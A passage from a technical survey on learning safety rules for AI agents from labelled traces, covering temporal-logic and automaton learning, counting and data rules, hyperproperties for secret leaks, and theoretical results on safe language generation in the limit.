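Finding the shortest rule can be hard even for a blacklist, which is a rule of the form "never do any of these actions". Suppose each forbidden trace contains several actions that never occur in a permitted trace. The shortest blacklist is then the smallest set of these actions that includes at least one from every forbidden trace. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Mascle and colleagues use the same idea, with the labels swapped, to prove that finding the shortest formula is hard when "eventually" and "or" are available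 and the number of actions can grow.

For a fixed set of actions, they classify all 32 families built from "eventually", "always", "next", "and" and "or". The problem takes polynomial time if the family contains none of these pairs:

- next and "and"
- next and "or"
- eventually and "and"
- always and "or"

Thirteen families meet this condition. For the other 19, deciding whether a formula of a given length fits is NP-complete, even with only two or three different actions.

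*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) extends the hardness result to "until" and other binary operators, which join two formulas. It uses infinite traces that end in a loop. It also shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of binary operators is fixed in advance. The read, send and clear formula has three ("implies", "or" and "until"), so a tight limit on these operators could make the search easier without excluding the rule.

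For formulas with only "next" and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a formula at most three times as long as the shortest one. No polynomial-time algorithm can give a comparable guarantee for DFAs unless P = NP.

### Adding constraints to the examples

Even the shortest formula that fits the traces may not express the intended rule. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must not get stuck in a dangerous region R. In the permitted trace it visits A and then stays in B, and in the forbidden trace it goes from B into R and stays there. A learner may return "start in A, then always be in B". This formula fits both traces, but it requires a particular route and doesn't mention R.

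The tool ATLAS lets the user supply traces and restrict the form of the formula. The user might require the form "always φ", where φ has no temporal operators, and ask for φ to mention certain statements as often as possible. A solver then searches for a formula that meets these requirements and fits the traces. In one example, the solver finds the rule that two processes are never both in their critical sections, the parts of a program that only one process may run at a time.

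Such a constraint can make unique characterization easy. With two basic statements, four labelled one-step traces are enough to identify any rule of the form "always φ", because they cover every combination of the statements. For the two processes, the trace with both in their critical sections is forbidden and the other three are permitted. But these rules can't depend on whether a read happened earlier, so the constraint would exclude the read, send and clear rule.

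Zhang and colleagues compared ATLAS with Flie, which searches for the shortest formula, and LTLSketcher, which fills gaps in a template. Each learner had 180 seconds per problem to find one of the formulas the researchers had specified as correct.

| Task | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for two processes sharing a resource | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Rules for a voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
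| Repairing a robot's specification | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Weakening a rule that is too strict | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |

The advantage comes largely from the extra information. The researchers designed these tasks to show the value of constraints, and the other tools couldn't express all of them. On 485 ordinary problems without constraints, ATLAS was only moderately faster than Flie, averaging 67 seconds against 97 with timeouts included. The results still show that a few well-chosen constraints can replace many traces, since the problems about two processes had only 12 to 16 traces each. But the user has to know enough about the rule to choose them.

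Another way to save time is to accept a formula that may not be the shortest. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that first searches for simple formulas describing events in a fixed order, such as "visit the office, then the container", and then combines them with "and" and "or" until the result fits the traces. It can return a usable formula early and look for shorter ones while time remains. Raha and colleagues report finding formulas about ten times as large as earlier methods could. But the algorithm leaves out "until", so it can't use the natural formula for the read, send and clear rule.

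### When the trace itself may be wrong

Logs can also contain recording errors. Suppose an agent reads a secret, clears it and sends a message, but the log omits the clear. A reviewer who knows what happened marks the run as permitted. The recorded trace is r – s, and an exact learner has to reject the true rule because the rule forbids that trace.

In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded trace with a group of possible originals. The group contains every trace that differs from the record in at most k entries, where an entry is the truth value of one basic statement at one step. The learned formula must correctly label at least one trace in each group, though the user can allow a share of the groups to fail. In the example, r c s is in the group when k = 1, so the true rule fits.

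These groups grow quickly. A trace with 20 steps and three basic statements has 60 entries, so if up to two may be wrong, there are 1,831 possible originals. Larger groups also make it easier for wrong formulas to fit.

Fahim and colleagues tested the method on ten small problems with known formulas. It often recovered more of the temporal structure than Flie, but none of the ten learned formulas was equivalent to the true one. In an air-conditioning example, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, the method instead learned that the air conditioning may be on only when the room is occupied, which allows it to stay off in a hot, occupied room.

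The most worrying result for safety came from a rule of the form "never p", for which the method returned "not p at the first step". This is N₁, the weakest of the rival rules that stop enforcing "never p" after n steps.

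## Rules that count, nest, handle data or compare runs

Some safety rules need more memory than any finite-state machine has. Suppose an agent can take a lock on a file (t), which keeps other programs out of it, and free a lock (f). The rule is that the agent must never have freed more locks than it has taken. This is a safety property because no later action can undo a violation. No DFA can check it, because after taking i locks the agent may free i but not i + 1. The traces t, t t, t t t and so on must therefore all lead to different states, and a DFA has only finitely many.

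### What shallow nesting leaves open

A DFA can still imitate the lock rule up to any fixed depth k. There are at least two ways to do it:

- Cₖ counts the locks held but stops counting at k, so it ignores any further takes.
- Eₖ counts correctly until the agent holds more than k locks, and permits everything from then on.

For k = 2, the labels are:

| Trace | Lock rule | C₂ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
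| t t f f | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| t t f f f | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| t t t f f f | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| t t t f f f f | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The three rules agree on every trace in which the agent never holds more than two locks at once. A sample whose nesting goes no deeper than k therefore can't show whether the operator meant the lock rule, Cₖ or Eₖ. The sample may also fit "at most k locks at once", which someone could easily have meant. Longer traces don't necessarily help, since an agent that takes and frees a single lock a million times never holds more than one at once.

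Cₖ is too strict, because its count never exceeds the true one, and Eₖ is too permissive. A learner that can only return DFAs must choose one like these, and it has to keep changing its guess as deeper nesting appears in the log.

Some counting rules can still be learned, though. Suppose the operator knows that the rule is a set of constraints of the form "never more x than y so far", where x and y are actions. With 20 actions, there are 380 such constraints. The cautious learner from earlier, which deletes each constraint that a permitted run breaks, works here too. By the same PAC bound, about 26,600 random permitted runs are enough for it to block at most 1% of new permitted runs, with 95% probability. Shallow runs can identify the lock rule within this class because the class does not contain Cₖ or Eₖ.

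### Grammars and nondeterministic automata

The usual notation for nested rules is a context-free grammar, a list of productions for replacing symbols until only actions are left. Three productions describe the lock rule:

S → ε, S → t S, S → t S f S.

The second produces a lock that the agent never frees, and the third produces one that it frees later. For example, S becomes t S, then t t S f S, and finally t t f.

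Context-free rules remain identifiable in the limit from complete labelled data, because learning by enumeration requires only that a program can list all grammars and decide whether a grammar permits a given trace. A standard algorithm makes that decision in time cubic in the length of the trace.

Efficiency is lost, however. De la Higuera proved in 1997 that context-free grammars do not meet the criterion of polynomial time and data. One reason is that a short grammar can describe a very high limit. Take the productions

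A₀ → A₁ A₁, A₁ → A₂ A₂, …, Aₙ₋₁ → Aₙ Aₙ, Aₙ → s, Aₙ → ε.

Each step doubles the number of symbols, so the grammar permits at most 2ⁿ sends. With n = 30, it has 32 productions and a limit of 1,073,741,824 sends. Only a trace that exceeds the limit distinguishes this rule from "any number of sends". By the same argument as for the earlier rule about waits and primes, this rule's characteristic sample must contain an exponentially long trace once n is large enough.

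Nondeterministic finite automata fail the criterion for a similar reason, although they describe only regular rules. A small automaton can describe a rule whose shortest violation is very long. In the rule about waits and primes, adding the primes 23 and 29 raises the number of states only from 79 to 131 but lengthens the shortest violation from about 9.7 million waits to about 6.5 billion.

The violation is not long compared with the DFA for that rule, so the result reflects only a different way of measuring the rule's size. An operator whose rule has a small DFA can ignore it. The lock rule has no DFA, so operators can't generally ignore the result for context-free rules on the same grounds.

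### How long the labelled traces must be

These examples raise the question of how deep or how long the traces in a sample must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies a learner that receives the label of every trace of up to N actions and returns the simplest rule that fits. If the true rule has a DFA with n states, and the simplest rule is the one with the fewest states, N = 2n − 2 is enough to identify the true rule.

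The proof uses the same pieces as the characteristic sample for RPNI, whose traces also have at most 2n − 2 actions, so two different rules with at most n states each must disagree on some trace of at most that length. Because the true DFA fits the traces, the learner never returns one with more than n states, and it therefore returns the true rule.

For the read, send and clear rule, n is 3 and the learner needs labels for the 121 traces of at most four actions. The dangerous alternative P₄, which enforces nothing after the fourth action, fits all 121 labels, but the learner rejects it because it needs more than three states.

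The theorem limits the length of the traces but gives no useful limit on their number. With 50 states and 20 actions, the length limit is 98 actions, and more than 10¹²⁷ traces fall within it. A characteristic sample contains a tiny fraction of them.

The length bound gives the learner a stopping point, which identification in the limit lacks. If the operator knows that n states are enough, the learner can report that its answer is correct once it has the label of every trace up to length 2n − 2. Chen and colleagues show that, for any reasonable measure of size, a learner can do this exactly when some program can compute a sufficient length from the size of the rule. With no limit on size, a learner can't do it even for the class of rules that permit only finitely many traces.

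### Why grammars have no such bound

For context-free grammars, no program can compute a sufficient length. Chen and colleagues derive this from an older theorem that no program can decide, for every pair of grammars, whether they describe the same language. Suppose there were a learner and a computable function N(c), such that the learner always found the right rule from the labels of all traces up to length N(c) when the grammar had size at most c. Then the following program would decide the question:

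1. Take two grammars, let c be the larger of their sizes, and compute N(c).
2. Compare the labels that the two grammars give to every trace of up to N(c) actions.
3. If some label differs, answer "different".
4. If all labels match, answer "the same". The learner would receive identical data for both grammars and return a single rule, which has to be correct for both.

No such program exists, so N(c) does not exist either. The theorem holds even for linear grammars, in which each production has at most one replaceable symbol on its right-hand side.

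For every grammar size, some trace length is still sufficient, because there are only finitely many grammars of that size and any two that are not equivalent differ on some trace. But an operator who has labelled every trace up to some length has no general way to tell whether that length is enough, even if they know the grammar's size.

Conversely, if a program can decide whether two rules in a class are the same, it can compute a bound on the length of the traces needed to separate different rules up to a given size. It goes through all the pairs, finds the shortest separating trace for each different pair, and takes the length of the longest one. This works for deterministic pushdown automata, which are finite-state machines with a stack and at most one possible next step, because Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that their equivalence is decidable. Such a machine can check the lock rule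 by adding an item to the stack for each take and removing one for each free. The lock rule therefore belongs to a class with a computable bound, although the bound may be far too large to use.

### Programs that count as transformers do

Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can also count. In 2024, Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. Its programs count how often a condition has held so far, and add, subtract and compare these counts. According to Chen and colleagues, C-RASP can express everything a transformer with finite-precision arithmetic can.

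The lock rule has a short C-RASP program with two layers of counting. At each step, the program counts the takes and frees so far and marks the step if there are more frees than takes. It then counts the marks and forbids the trace if there are any.

Chen and colleagues prove length bounds for two restricted classes of these programs. The bounds again assume only two actions and a learner that returns the simplest consistent rule.

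In the one-layer class, a program compares the number of times one action occurs with a share of the trace's length. If that action is s, the condition is

a · (number of sends) − b · (length) − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T. For instance, a = 10, b = 3 and d = 0 gives "more than three in ten actions are sends". Traces of length O(T²) are enough.

In the two-layer class, the program makes K such comparisons at every step, without the constant d. It then checks whether a weighted total of the steps at which they held exceeds a fixed share of the trace's length, such as whether the frees were ahead of the takes at more than a tenth of the steps. The bound for this class is T^(O(K)), which is polynomial in T if K is fixed but grows exponentially with K.

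The proof for two layers replaces each trace with the fraction of time that each comparison held. If two programs differ, they give opposite answers on some region of possible fractions. Because the numbers in the programs are not too large, this region can't be arbitrarily small, so some trace of limited length has fractions inside it. Chen and colleagues have no matching lower bound, but their best guess is that lengths of roughly T^K are necessary when K is at most about log T.

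The exact lock rule falls outside the two-layer class because programs in that class respond only to shares of the trace. The rule forbids a trace that begins with one illegal free and continues with only takes, but permits a trace of only takes. Any program in the class gives both traces the same answer once they are long enough, because the single free becomes too small a share to matter. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their proof extends to programs with constant terms in their layers or with three layers.

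These bounds also assume an ideal learner with unlimited computing time. Gradient training may behave quite differently. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, transformers trained on short inputs failed on longer ones for most tasks.

### Limits on amounts

In a rule about payments, each possible amount is a separate action, so the alphabet is huge or infinite. A symbolic automaton therefore labels each transition with a condition instead of a single action. For the rule "no payment of 100 or more", the automaton stays in its permitted state for amounts below 100 and moves to "violated" for amounts of 100 or more.

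The learner now has to find the limit as well as the states. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, illustrate the problem with a sample that permits 0 and forbids 100, so the limit could be anywhere in between. An ordinary DFA learner seldom has this problem, because its sample usually contains every action.

Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (*Inferring Symbolic Automata*, 2021) proved that symbolic automata are nevertheless efficiently identifiable when the conditions are ranges on an ordered scale, such as amounts or times, or combinations of ranges. The teacher represents each range by its smallest value. This turns the symbolic automaton into an ordinary DFA over a few values, which has a characteristic sample of polynomial size. The learner first removes any traces containing values that the teacher's DFA doesn't use, since these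 could interfere with learning the DFA. It then recovers the DFA and extends each value into a range that ends just before the next value leading to a different state.

That last step makes the method fragile. If the sample isn't characteristic, the learner may throw away traces it needs, end up with an automaton that contradicts the sample, and fall back on a prefix tree that doesn't generalise. Habermehl and Loulergue give a five-trace sample where changing a single 100 to 99 has this effect.

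The paper's own algorithm, SAI, always generalises when the alphabet is infinite. It begins by treating all amounts alike, so that traces differ only in length. Where the labels conflict, it splits a range in two at the highest point that resolves the conflict. It merges states much as RPNI does. SAI also needs fewer traces than the earlier method. For an automaton with 10 states and 30 transitions, the paper's formulas give at most 370 traces, compared with up to 27,100 for the earlier method.

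For the payment rule, four traces are enough for SAI:

- permitted: the empty trace and a payment of 0
- forbidden: a payment of 100, and a payment of 100 followed by one of 0

SAI learns the correct limit only if the sample contains a payment of exactly 100. If the lowest forbidden payment in the sample is 5,000 and all permitted ones are below 100, SAI sets the limit at 5,000 and permits a payment of 4,999. A safety rule should err towards forbidding too much instead. A learner could do this by forbidding everything above the largest permitted payment in the sample, though this would block some legitimate payments until the sample contained one of 99.

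The positive result depends on the ordered scale. Suppose instead that each action has many yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the recipient is outside the company or the file is encrypted, and a rule may combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Fisman and colleagues proved that symbolic automata with such conditions are not efficiently identifiable unless P = NP. The difficulty is easy to see from their definition of "efficiently", which requires that a program can compute the characteristic sample from the automaton in polynomial time.

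For any condition φ on the attributes, the rule "no action may satisfy φ" differs from the rule that permits everything if some combination of attributes satisfies φ. One of the two rules' characteristic samples must then contain an action that satisfies φ. Checking every action in the two samples would therefore reveal whether φ can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem. Fisman and colleagues also have a negative result for learners that may make queries about chosen traces and complete rules.

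When there are few attributes, an ordinary DFA can easily treat each combination of their values as a letter. Ten binary attributes give only 1,024 combinations, but thirty give more than a billion.

A symbolic automaton checks each action's data separately, so it can't express the rule that an agent may delete only files it created in the same run. This rule needs a machine with registers to store values. Balachander, Filiot and Gentilini's version of RPNI learns such rules from a polynomial amount of training data, provided the rules only test whether values are equal.

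### Rules that compare runs

"The output must not depend on the secret" is a different kind of rule, because no single run can break it. Suppose the secret is yes or no, and the agent replies 0 or 1. If a reviewer sees one run in which the secret is yes and the reply is 1, the agent may always reply 1, which leaks nothing, or its reply may reveal the secret. Every other single run is just as ambiguous. If a run is labelled "permitted" whenever some agent obeying the rule could produce it, then every run is permitted, as it would be with no rule. A learner therefore cannot distinguish this rule from no rule, however many such labels it gets.

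Two runs are enough to show the leak. If the secret is yes in one and no in the other, the agent's other inputs are the same, and the replies differ, then the output depends on the secret. Rules of this kind are hyperproperties, which specify the sets of runs a system may have rather than the individual runs. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2020) covers hyperproperties for which every violation shows in at most k finite beginnings of runs and no continuation can repair it. The rule about the secret is of this type, with k = 2.

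The labels then belong on pairs of runs. Reading the two runs side by side gives a single trace whose letters are pairs of actions, and a DFA with three states can check it:

| State | Same public input, same output | Same public input, different output | Different public input |
|---|---|---|---|
| together (start) | together | violated | apart |
| apart | apart | apart | apart |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

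The table leaves out the secret because runs with the same public inputs must produce the same outputs, whatever the secret is. If the public inputs differ, the outputs may differ too.

This means the earlier methods for DFAs can be used again. RPNI can learn the automaton from a characteristic sample of labelled pairs. Finkbeiner and colleagues adapted L*. Their learner starts by querying single traces. When a counterexample contains more traces than the sets queried so far, the learner moves to larger sets and keeps its earlier answers by repeating one trace in each old set. It needs at most n equivalence queries for an automaton with n states if the counterexamples are as short as possible and contain no more traces than the rule requires.

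A set of runs has no order, so a pair of runs must get the same label whichever comes first. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that each regular rule of this type has a unique smallest DFA that ignores the order of the runs and accepts every violation involving up to k runs, where k is as small as possible. This DFA gives the learner a definite target, as the smallest DFA does for ordinary regular rules.

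The main drawback is the size of the alphabet. Twenty actions make 400 pairs and 8,000 triples, and the running time of the adapted L* grows exponentially with k. For a three-state automaton, the earlier bound on the size of a characteristic sample rises from 360 traces to 7,200 pairs of traces. Undecidability returns with larger logics such as HyperLTL, which extends LTL with phrases such as "for every run" and "there is a run". No program can answer equivalence queries for all of HyperLTL, but Finkbeiner and colleagues give procedures that answer both kinds of query for safety formulas that use only "for every run".

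An ordinary log of a thousand runs contains 499,500 pairs, but few are useful. A pair can reveal a leak only if the secrets differ and the public inputs match for long enough, which rarely happens by chance. The pairs also share runs, so they aren't independent and the PAC bound doesn't apply to them directly. Someone who can rerun the agent with only the secret changed can produce much better evidence. Even then, a language model that samples its words at random may give two different replies without leaking anything, which would be a violation under the rule as stated.

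An operator can avoid comparing runs by enforcing a stricter rule that a single run can break. The read, send and clear rule does this if clearing removes every effect of the secret, including any effect on what the agent does next. Each trace can then be labelled on its own, but the rule also blocks harmless messages after a read, such as a note that says only that the task is finished.

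## Permitted and harmful text that overlap

In the earlier cases the learner had to find a rule. A text generator, such as a language model, only has to produce acceptable text, which sounds easier. Suppose it is given examples of useful text and, separately, examples of harmful text. The two can overlap, since an account of how a poison works may help both a doctor and a murderer. Let K be the set of useful strings and H the set of harmful ones. The generator should produce only strings in K \ H, the useful strings that are not harmful.

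Without H, this task really is easier than finding the rule. With H, no method works in general.

### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting but changed the task. The generator has a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, all infinite, and can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate. One of the candidates is K. An adversary shows the strings of K one at a time, in any order, and after each one the generator outputs a string. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a string in K that the adversary hasn't yet shown. The generator receives no feedback on its outputs.

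Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every countable list of infinite candidate languages, a single algorithm can see examples from an unknown language on the list and eventually generate only new strings that belong to it. Gold's theorem shows that no algorithm can always identify the language from such examples, even if the candidates are limited to regular languages.

An obvious method is to generate from the first candidate that contains all the examples so far. This fails if some candidate before K on the list strictly contains K. No example will ever contradict that candidate, and its extra strings are wrong. A smaller candidate would be safer, but there may be no smallest one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore call a candidate critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. Their method has three steps:

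1. After t examples, find the critical candidates among the first t on the list.
2. Choose the critical candidate furthest down the list.
3. Output the first string in it that the adversary hasn't shown.

Only finitely many candidates come before K. Each either contains all of K or lacks some string of K. If it lacks one, that string eventually appears and eliminates the candidate. Once all such candidates are eliminated, K is critical. Any critical candidate later in the list must be a subset of K, so from then on the method always generates from K or a subset of it.

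For example, suppose the candidate rules are "any number of sends" (A) and "at most n sends" (Aₙ), listed as A, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. If the largest number of sends in any example so far is m, the critical candidates are A and Aₘ, so the method soon generates from Aₘ. If the true rule is A, m may keep growing, and the method may keep switching to a new Aₘ forever. In that case it never identifies the rule, but all its outputs are permitted.

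A program can't directly check whether one infinite language contains another, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's full algorithm compares the candidates on a finite number of strings and gradually adds more.

The guarantee doesn't require variety. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the example of a generator that outputs only strings of even length, which counts as a success if every string is permitted. A generator also doesn't provide a safety specification, because an operator can't use it to decide whether a particular trace from another system is permitted.

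### Adding harmful examples

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) added the harmful set, H, so there are now two lists of candidates, one for K and one for H. At each step the adversary shows a string with the label 1 if it comes from K or 0 if it comes from H. Every string in K eventually appears with a 1, and every string in H with a 0. A string in both sets eventually gets both labels, but the second may come much later than the first.

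An operator who keeps a log of completed tasks and a separate file of incident reports might have data like this. A run could be logged as a success months before it appears in a report.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues define two tasks:

- In safe identification, the learner guesses after each example which language equals K \ H. To make this possible, the list of candidates for K also includes K \ H. From some point on, every guess must be right.
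- In safe generation, the generator outputs a string after each example. If K \ H is infinite, then from some point on every output must be a string in K \ H that hasn't yet appeared. If K \ H is finite or empty, the generator must eventually output only the symbol ⊥, meaning that it has nothing safe to produce.

The duty to output ⊥ also covers finite sets because the adversary can show every safe string, leaving no new ones.

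### Why the safe part can't be identified

The proof uses integers in place of strings. K is the set of all integers, so the examples of useful text don't help identify which integers are safe. H contains 0, 2, 4 and so on, plus either all the negative integers or only those down to some −a.

| Phase | Harmful numbers | Guess that ends the phase | Next harmful example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, … | all negative numbers and positive odd numbers | −1 |
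| 2 | the same and −1 | numbers up to −2 and positive odd numbers | −2 |
| 3 | the same and −2 | numbers up to −3 and positive odd numbers | −3 |
| and so on | | | |

In each phase, the adversary keeps showing integers as useful and the numbers in the second column as harmful. The third column gives the correct guess for that phase. If the learner never makes this guess, the phase never ends and the learner never finds the right answer. Once the learner makes it, the adversary shows the next negative number as harmful, which makes the guess wrong and starts a new phase.

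If every phase ends, every negative number eventually appears as harmful. The safe set is then just the positive odd numbers, and the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses. The same argument showed that a learner with only a log of incidents fails.

These lists do not prevent safe generation, however, because the positive odd numbers are safe in every phase and a generator can keep producing new ones. The impossibility of safe generation therefore needs a separate proof.

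### Why safe generation fails too

Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples of it, because a learner could use a safe generator to compare languages.

1. The learner keeps the candidates that contain all the examples so far.
2. For each pair of candidates M and N, it runs the safe generator with M as the useful language and N as the harmful one. If N contains M, nothing is safe, and the generator should eventually output ⊥. If it outputs a string in M but not in N, then N doesn't contain M.
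3. The learner sorts the candidates so that each language comes before any larger language that contains it.
4. It guesses the first candidate in the sorted list.

This is meant to overcome the main obstacle to identification, which is that examples can't rule out a larger language containing the true one. But the proof has a gap, because it assumes that at some point the examples have eliminated every wrong candidate that might come before the true one, and there may be infinitely many of these. For example, suppose the true language consists of 0, 2, 4 and so on, together with all the negative numbers. Each version that stops at some −a is smaller, so the learner puts it ahead of the true language. If the negative numbers appear slowly enough, a version with a larger a has always joined the list by the time the examples eliminate the previous one, so the learner never settles on the true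 language.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also prove directly, without this reduction, that safe generation is impossible, even if the generator can ask whether one language contains another. To illustrate the idea, let the useful strings be a, aa, aaa and so on. The harmful strings are b, bb, bbb and so on, together with either the useful strings up to some length n or all the useful strings.

The adversary starts with some n and waits for the generator to output a useful string longer than n. If this never happens, the generator fails, because all useful strings longer than n are safe. If it does happen, the adversary increases n so that this string becomes harmful, and waits again. If this continues forever, all the useful strings turn out to be harmful, so the generator should eventually have output only ⊥, but it kept producing harmful strings.

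Dropping the duty to output ⊥ would make this case easy, since the generator could always choose a string longer than any it had seen marked harmful. It wouldn't make safe generation possible in general. Number all strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider two possibilities:

- Every string is useful, and the even-numbered ones are harmful.
- The useful strings are the even-numbered ones and the first n odd-numbered ones. The harmful strings are the multiples of 4 and all even numbers up to m.

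The adversary begins with the second possibility and shows all n odd numbers. The generator must then produce an even number that isn't harmful. When it does, the adversary increases m to make that number harmful, adds one more odd number to the useful strings, and continues. If this never stops, the first possibility is true. The odd numbers are then all safe, and there are infinitely many of them, but the generator has produced harmful strings infinitely often.

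### Why harmful examples are weaker than full labels

A learner can identify any of these lists from Gold's informant, which eventually labels every string correctly. Harmful examples provide less information than the informant in two ways.

Strings that belong to neither K nor H never get a label, so the learner can't distinguish them from strings that haven't appeared yet. A "useful" label is also provisional, because the adversary may later show the same string as harmful.

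Anastasopoulos and colleagues give the unlabelled strings as the main reason for the failure. But in their proof with integers, every integer is useful and so gets a label, so the provisional labels alone cause it. These labels also cause generation to fail. If K and H never overlapped, a "useful" label would be final, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm would eventually produce only safe strings, even if many strings never got a label.

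This suggests a practical remedy if reviewers reliably flag every harmful run within, say, 90 days. Any run still unflagged after that is safe, so it is an ordinary example of K \ H. If K \ H is infinite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that generating from it is possible in principle.

### When safe generation is possible

Safe generation is also possible if K and H have only finitely many strings in common. All the shared strings eventually appear as useful examples, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm never outputs a string that has already appeared. The algorithm therefore becomes safe without using the harmful examples.

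The problem is also solvable when every candidate for K contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The generator can use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method to choose a candidate that is either K or a part of it. For H, it can use the simple method that failed for K, taking the first candidate that contains all the harmful examples so far. This choice eventually settles on H or a larger language that contains it. Even if the generator avoids more than H, the assumption guarantees that infinitely many safe strings remain. Without that assumption, the same choices may leave nothing to output even though safe strings exist.

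The third case requires that both lists be identifiable from examples and that the generator can determine whether safe strings remain. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that neither condition is enough alone. In particular, no program can decide for every pair of infinite sets whether one contains the other, even from complete descriptions. For regular languages, though, a program can combine the two DFAs and check whether infinitely many safe strings remain. An operator with a finite list of regular candidates for each set therefore meets both conditions.

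Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of harm make the task easier, and that a very broad definition can make it impossible. A rule such as "avoid every string that contains the word *bomb*" should be easy to follow. But a narrow definition helps only if it covers the harm that matters. Otherwise the generator can meet its guarantee and still produce harmful text that the definition leaves out.

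### How many examples generation needs

Even when generation is possible, it may take an impractical number of examples. In another paper called *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) studied how many examples are enough for a finite list of candidates, whichever candidate is true and whatever examples appear. Their results concern K alone, but harmful examples don't necessarily reduce the number needed, since H may be unrelated to K.

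The difficulty arises when several candidates have a large but finite set of strings in common. Suppose there are 20 actions and two candidate rules:

- each odd-numbered action occurs at most once, and each even-numbered action at least once
- each odd-numbered action occurs at least once, and each even-numbered action at most once

A trace satisfies both rules exactly when every action occurs once, so the rules share 20! traces, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A generator given all of them still can't determine which rule is true, and every new trace breaks at least one of the rules. Arenas and colleagues build on earlier work to show that this kind of finite overlap is the only obstacle. A given number of examples is enough exactly when it exceeds the size of every finite set of strings shared by some of the candidates.

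For context-free grammars, no program can compute a sufficient number of examples, even when there are only two candidates. Arenas and colleagues prove this using the halting problem, which is that no program can determine in every case whether a given program ever stops. They construct two grammars from any given program. If the program stops after t steps, the grammars share exactly 2ᵗ strings, each of which records the whole run. One grammar checks half of the steps and the other checks the rest. There are 2ᵗ shared strings because each step can use either of two separator symbols.

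If a million examples were enough for these two grammars, the program would either stop within 19 steps, because 2ᵗ would have to be less than a million, or never stop. Running it for 19 steps would show which. A method for computing a sufficient number of examples for every pair of grammars would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists, even though some finite number is enough for each pair.

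The result also holds for deterministic pushdown automata. A program can compute what length of traces is enough to identify a rule in that class when both labels are available, but no program can compute how many permitted examples alone are enough to generate traces that follow the rule.

For regular languages, a bound exists, but with two actions and two candidate automata of ten states each, it is 2¹⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a much smaller bound for partially ordered automata, which can never return to a state after leaving it. With the same numbers of actions, candidates and states, 2¹⁹ (524,288) examples are enough. "Never send after a read" has such an automaton, but the read, send and clear rule doesn't, because clearing the secret returns the automaton to an earlier state.

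Butoi and Cotterell also show that if k of the examples are wrong, the bound for these regular classes rises by only k times the number of candidates. Letting the generator query the labels of a few strings can reduce the bound exponentially. But the bound for context-free grammars remains uncomputable in every setting they study.

### How much weight the impossibility deserves

All these results describe the worst case. In the proofs, the adversary waits for the generator's output before deciding what to label as harmful. Ordinary users' requests don't follow a generator's mistakes so closely, although people trying to get around its safeguards may. The impossibility theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some order of examples, but it doesn't show that such orders are common. Still, a generator with ordinary logs also has to distinguish safe text from harmful text that nobody has flagged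 yet.

The lists of candidates are also artificial, as Anastasopoulos and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call their model deliberately broad. The example with a's and b's is unrealistic because knowing which short strings are harmful doesn't help to predict which longer ones are. The languages themselves aren't complicated, since all the sets in the example are regular. Operators usually know more about why text is harmful, and the tractable cases show that such knowledge can help.

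The requirement that errors eventually stop may also be too strict. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets a generator make errors forever, as long as the share of wrong outputs is at most β in the limit. Even β = 0 allows infinitely many errors. For example, a generator that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 errors in its first million outputs and 30 in its first billion. That rate is excellent if the errors are ungrammatical sentences, but perhaps not if they are working recipes for poison.

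Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some collections of languages can be generated with an error rate of β = 0 but not with finitely many errors. For every β above 0, there is also a collection that can be generated at that error rate but at no lower one. These collections are all uncountable, so no list, even an infinite one, could contain all their languages. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already makes only finitely many errors.

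Allowing errors can still help with countable collections if the examples leave out much of K. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) describes a generator that occasionally tries strings it is less sure of, with an error rate that falls towards zero. It can produce nearly all of K even when the examples cover almost none of it. In this case, the best previous guarantee on the share of K produced by generators that eventually stop making errors falls towards zero.

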